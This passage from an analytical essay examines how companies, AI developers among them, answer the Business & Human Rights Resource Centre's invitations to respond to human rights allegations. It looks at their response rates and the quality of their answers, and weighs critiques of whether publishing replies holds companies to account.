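| Undated | Chatbots and Russian disinformation | Invitation | 10 | 0 |
| April 2025 | Military AI and cloud services in Gaza | Invitation | 6 | 1 |
| July 2025 | Gendered harms | Invitation | 11 | 2 |
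| December 2025 | Sora videos of immigration raids | Invitation | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | Data centres and Dalit communities in India | Invitation | 8 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Investors in Palantir | Invitation | 14 | 9 |

These cases do not give a meaningful overall response rate, because they are prominent cases rather than a random sample of the Centre's requests, and the Gaza survey dominates the total. Across the nine rows with a known result, companies answered 20 of 159 requests, or 13 per cent. Without the Gaza survey, they answered 16 of 55, or 29 per cent. Neither figure is comparable with the Centre's 48 per cent response rate for the sector.

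The Centre approached Google and Microsoft in six of these cases each, and neither ever answered. Microsoft had previously answered more often. Kamminga found that it responded to nine of 12 invitations up to January 2014. The six cases leave out any other invitations Microsoft received in these years, and two of them were not about an allegation, but six unanswered invitations are unlikely to be due to chance.

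### Response rates of individual AI developers

The Centre's page for OpenAI showed a response rate of 15 per cent in July and late August 2026, and 25 per cent by 28 November. The Centre does not show how many invitations these rates are based on. A single answer cannot produce 15 per cent, because one in six rounds to 17 per cent and one in seven to 14. The smallest numbers that round to 15 per cent are two answers out of 13, so if the rate covers every invitation, the Centre had approached OpenAI at least 13 times by July.

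For the rate to rise to 25 per cent, OpenAI must also have given at least two more answers, unless the Centre removed some invitations from the count. With 13 invitations, a third answer would have brought the rate to only 23 per cent, and with more invitations the rate would have been lower still. Four answers out of 16 would fit. OpenAI thus seems to have become more responsive during the autumn of 2026, though with numbers this small, a few replies can change the rate considerably. OpenAI answered one of the five invitations about democracy, disinformation, Gaza, Sora and India, but these are less than half of the invitations it has received.

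In August 2026, the Centre's pages for Anthropic and x.AI showed no response rate, although the Centre had recorded both companies as not responding about NewsGuard's test. The Centre may omit the rate when it is zero or when a company has had very few invitations. Either way, the missing rate is no reason to judge them more favourably than OpenAI, which has a low response rate but has answered some of its invitations.

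## Does publishing replies and silences hold companies to account?

When the Centre publishes a company's reply, or reports that the company did not reply, it gives investors, regulators and campaigners information they can use to press the company. Some companies have changed course after hearing from the Centre, though unions or campaigners were often pressing them too. The Centre cannot compel an answer, and it does not rule on who is right.

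### The case for the method

Kamminga argued that naming and shaming will remain the main way to hold companies to account until all of them carry out effective due diligence. It works by threatening a company's reputation, and it can do so even if the accusation is wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, and Shell's petrol sales in Germany fell by 20 per cent. Greenpeace's campaign relied on figures that turned out to be wrong. Publishing a company's answer beside the allegation gives the company some protection against mistaken accusations, and gives its critics a statement they can check.

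The Centre can also reach companies that would ignore a small group. A village association may not know whom to contact at a company headquartered on another continent, and the company loses little by ignoring its letter. The Centre knows whom to write to, and tells thousands of readers if the company doesn't reply. In its 2016 notice *Requesting feedback on our Company Response Mechanism*, the Centre claimed that no other mechanism on corporate abuses had the same "global reach and scale".

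The accumulated record is also useful for research. In 2008 John Ruggie, the UN special representative behind the UN Guiding Principles, used about 320 of the Centre's entries to study patterns of abuse across industries and regions. There was no universal database of allegations, and Ruggie called the Centre's library "the most comprehensive, objective source available".

### Conflict minerals, 2012

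Kamminga credits the mechanism with helping to bring about a US regulation on "conflict minerals" from the Democratic Republic of Congo. A provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation law, was to make companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) check their supply chains for these minerals. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed the implementing rules. Global Witness had linked eleven companies to the Chamber. Seven of them responded to the Centre, which drew attention to the four that had not. Microsoft, General Electric and Motorola Solutions distanced themselves from the Chamber's position, and the SEC adopted the rules soon afterwards.

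Kamminga concluded that the Centre had shamed companies into taking a position, shown that the Chamber did not speak for all its members, and so "enabled" the SEC to act. The second claim is convincing because three large companies had publicly disagreed with the Chamber. Kamminga does not show the third, relying on the order of events and citing nothing from the SEC that mentions the companies' answers. Congress had already passed the law, so the SEC had a reason to act whatever the companies said. Global Witness had exposed the companies' ties to the Chamber before the Centre wrote to them, and might have drawn the same statements without the Centre. Kamminga states that the article does not test whether the mechanism is effective.

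### Answers without content

Motorola Solutions was far less forthcoming in 2016. In a report, the campaign group Facing Finance had criticised it for designing and supplying surveillance systems for Israeli settlements. The company sent the Centre a short statement saying that it obeyed the law, had human rights policies and supported efforts towards peace in the Middle East. The statement did not mention surveillance or settlements. In the same report, Facing Finance had accused ExxonMobil of several abuses, including involvement in torture and killings by the Indonesian military. ExxonMobil replied that the report contained "multiple inaccuracies", but did not identify any.

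Both statements counted as responses, and Aaron Marr Page, a law professor and human rights lawyer, used them as examples in a critique of the mechanism published on HuffPost in 2016. He accepted that an evasive answer can show what a company would rather not discuss. One of the Centre's staff told him that the aim was to let others scrutinise the information. Page objected that critics cannot scrutinise a claim of inaccuracy if they do not know what they are supposed to have got wrong. Facing Finance similarly complained, in a rejoinder to company responses, that some gave too little detail for it to reply accurately.

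Research on mining, oil and gas companies suggests that such answers are common. In *Extracting Legitimacy*, Maher, Neumann and Lykke (2021) analysed 162 responses that ten of these companies had sent the Centre over 14 years. They began with four categories from earlier research: denying the event, excusing it, justifying it and conceding the criticism. They then had to add evasion, for companies that refused to engage with the accusation, and found that evasion and self-promotion were the most common responses. Neumann and Lykke's earlier thesis, *Business and Human Rights* (2019), covered 147 responses and also found that companies often justified themselves by appealing to their legal rights. NXP made a similar appeal over holiday work in the Philippines. Neither study covers technology companies, which may answer differently.

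For its 2015 briefing *Is the UK living up to its business & human rights commitments?*, the Centre tried to measure the quality of British companies' answers by sorting them on a five-point scale, which Kamminga sets out in full.

| Score | What the company did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Failed to address the concerns |
| 1 | Addressed them generally, in limited detail |
| 2 | Addressed them point by point |
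| 3 | Addressed them point by point and showed openness to investigating |
| 4 | Addressed them and entered into genuine dialogue with civil society or victims |

Motorola Solutions' statement on the settlements would score 0. Palantir's 2025 letter is harder to score, because the company answered the claims about two named targeting systems but did not describe its other Israeli programmes.

The scale measures how far a company engages with an allegation, not whether its answer is true. A detailed lie would score 2, and so would an accurate rebuttal of a false allegation unless the company also offered to investigate or talk. The scale would still distinguish a company that answers all ten invitations with empty statements from one that gives serious answers to four out of ten. On response rate alone, the first company would score higher, with 100 per cent against 40.

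Kamminga worried that publishing each company's response rate, which the Centre had then just begun to do, would encourage empty answers from public relations departments. Such answers should have raised the average response rate, but it has apparently fallen. This suggests that many companies do not care enough about their rate to send even an empty reply.

### When the accuser cannot reply

The exchange can also help the company more than the people accusing it. Page's main example is a dispute between Occidental Petroleum and farming families with claims to land near its Caño Limón oil field in Colombia. In 2011 a court upheld the families' claim but ordered compensation and resettlement, not the return of the land. After years of receiving neither, some families moved back. A local group then announced a protest, alleging that the police and Occidental had threatened, harassed and tried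 to evict the families.

The Centre asked Occidental to respond and published its answer in the Weekly Update of 1 October 2014. Occidental called the families "illegal squatters", blamed them for environmental damage and said their leaders had no interest in an agreement, although the protest announcement had asked for resettlement. It did not address its alleged part in the harassment. The announcement was available only in Spanish, so English-speaking readers had Occidental's full account but little more than a caption about the families' complaint. In July 2015 the two sides signed an agreement in which Occidental promised, among other things, not to take legal action against the protesters. When Page wrote in 2016, the Centre's English webpage still had only the company's answer.

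Without the Centre, few of its readers would have heard of the dispute, and Page acknowledged that this publicity might be better than nothing. But a right to send a rejoinder is of little use to people who may not know that the company has answered. IndustriALL and Facing Finance, which sent rejoinders, have staff for such work, as does Transparentem, which investigates working conditions in supply chains. Transparentem's *Limited Progress Toward Remediation and Lack of Transparency* (2024) challenged clothing brands' answers about the treatment of migrant workers in Mauritius.

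### No penalty, and no remedy

The UN Guiding Principles have three pillars: the state's duty to protect people from abuse, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy. The third is often called the forgotten pillar, and the mechanism does little to provide remedies. A company can deny or ignore an allegation without paying compensation or facing a hearing.

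The Centre has reached a similar conclusion about the limits of voluntary disclosure. For five years it ran a registry of the statements that companies must publish under Britain's Modern Slavery Act, and collected more than 16,000. According to its 2020/21 impact report, 40 per cent of companies persistently failed to comply and none had faced an injunction or administrative penalty. The Centre called for binding rules to replace voluntary reporting, and now campaigns for laws that would make human rights due diligence compulsory. It therefore does not treat its own invitations to respond as a substitute for regulation.

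Publicity also depends on campaigners or journalists already being interested in the company. The Centre's regional researchers can find complaints that the international press misses, but they cannot invite a response to an abuse that nobody has reported. Some companies have little to fear from bad publicity. Seven of the twelve companies with the worst response records in Kamminga's study were state-owned, and such companies often do not sell to consumers who could boycott them.

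### The reforms proposed in 2016

Page proposed three changes:

- **A right of rebuttal.** The Centre would warn the accuser as soon as a company said it was preparing an answer, so that a rebuttal could appear with it or soon after. The author of a report on illegally mined gold had received no such warning before the Centre published a hostile letter from a company's lawyers beside her work.
- **Help with rebuttals.** Volunteer lawyers or specialist groups would assist people who could not write one alone. This already happened occasionally. When the cement company Cemex said that it did not supply "illegal settlements" in the West Bank, meaning those that Israel had not approved, the Centre obtained statements from scholars of international law on the meaning of the term.
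- **Minimum questions.** A company would have to address each key allegation, describe any relevant due diligence and identify a process through which victims could seek an impartial decision. If it did not, the Centre would publish the allegation first and the answer later.

Page conceded that the minimum questions might discourage companies from replying, but he believed that more than 86 per cent of them replied. The average response rate is now 43 per cent, so the Centre has more reason to avoid discouraging them. But readers would lose very little without a statement like Motorola Solutions'.

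The Centre responded to the criticism by reposting the article on its website on 17 May 2016 and opening a consultation eight days later. It asked for help in dealing with evasive and aggressive answers, and accepted comments until 7 June.

The Centre does not seem to have published the results, so its later practice is the only evidence of any changes. In 2026 it published Meta's two-sentence reply about data centres in India, so it has not adopted a strict minimum standard. Its company pages do not grade answers either. The Centre still publishes rejoinders and sometimes invites companies to answer them, but it had already done both for NXP in 2014, before Page wrote.

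### Should the Centre be neutral?

The Centre's director, Phil Bloomer, told Page that the Centre was not neutral, yet its 2020/21 impact report describes it as "fair, objective and data-driven". These statements are compatible if the Centre favours human rights in general but treats both sides fairly in a particular dispute. Page compared this role to that of a referee who is impartial between the players but strict about the rules. He thought this kind of fairness was worth keeping, partly because companies would not otherwise trust the Centre.

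The comparison does not settle what the rules should be. Giving each side the same space favours the one with lawyers and press officers, as it did in Colombia. But if the Centre rejected answers that failed to engage with human rights, it would have to judge them, and a company could reasonably question whether an organisation that campaigns for stricter laws should do so.

The Centre's other work also gives both companies and their critics grounds to question its independence from disputes. In 2020 it sought a response from the British clothing retailer NEXT about unpaid workers at a supplier's factory in Cambodia, while also supporting the workers' side in negotiations. In Kenya it worked alongside villagers in their dealings with the agricultural company Kakuzi, then trained some of Kakuzi's security staff at the company's request. Neither case shows that the Centre treated anyone unfairly,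 but publishing each side's words in full is the simplest protection against suspicion of bias. The Centre once promised to do this, but has dropped the promise without publicly explaining why.

### Is silence deliberate, and is it a breach?

Kamminga's claim that silence is deliberate, and therefore a breach of due diligence, is most convincing for companies that clearly choose when to answer. China National Petroleum Corporation ignored six reports about its pipeline projects in Myanmar and then sent a detailed reply to the seventh, which Kamminga read as a possible change of policy. A single failure to reply is much weaker evidence of intent, given the contact errors in the Gaza survey and the short deadlines OpenAI faced.

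A company that deliberately ignores the Centre may still respond to critics elsewhere. OpenAI and Microsoft both ignored the Centre's 2025 invitations to respond about military AI, but OpenAI later answered Amnesty International on the subject and Microsoft issued a public statement. The Centre's record alone is therefore not enough to establish a breach of due diligence. Kamminga's more cautious conclusion, that repeated silence justifies a closer look, is easier to defend.

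Companies that stay silent do not usually tell the Centre why. In *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, the political scientist Calvin Thrall (2021) suggests that some do so because a public answer can draw attention to an allegation that few people had noticed. Silence would then make sense for a company whose accusers have little reach, and those are the accusers the Centre most wants to help.

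### Do answers lead to better conduct?

The Centre's 2020/21 impact report describes several apparent successes. The printing company Vistaprint had dismissed 80 trainees in Tunisia early in the pandemic. Unions and activists called for them to be reinstated, and the Centre asked Vistaprint's owner, Cimpress, to respond. Cimpress replied that it had offered all of them their jobs back, and credited "concerns from our team members". The Centre's contribution is clearer in the case of NEXT, which eventually promised financial support to 900 workers from the Cambodian factory, because the Centre and a local partner had discovered that the factory supplied NEXT. Ebos, a medical supplier in New Zealand, stopped importing a brand of gloves after the Centre pointed out its links to Top Glove, a Malaysian manufacturer accused of using forced migrant labour.

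These cases show that an approach from the Centre can matter, but not how often, because the Centre chose them for a report on its achievements and does not say how many approaches changed nothing. In 2015 Kamminga called for research on whether companies that answer later change their practices more than companies that do not, and whether a thorough answer predicts a larger change. Maher, Neumann and Lykke studied the wording of answers, and Thrall studied which companies send them, so neither project settles these questions.

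Thrall's work bears on this question indirectly. He examined how the world's largest multinationals responded to the Centre and found that membership of the UN Global Compact made them more likely to answer. In the 2020 manuscript of the study, his most cautious estimate of the increase was 14.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 5.2 to 24. The gap remained when he compared members and non-members named in the same allegation. He also used past membership rates in each company's country and industry to account for the possibility that more responsive companies choose to join. These checks make his study better evidence that membership itself matters than the raw gap in Kamminga's figures. He argues that a link to the UN makes answering less risky because it lets a company present an allegation as a lapse in an otherwise good record.

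But Thrall also cites a 2015 study by Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash, who found that members of the Compact improved only where they were already strong and got worse where they were weak. If both findings are right, joining the Compact makes companies more willing to answer their critics without making them behave better overall. A rising response rate would then be poor evidence that companies were treating people better.
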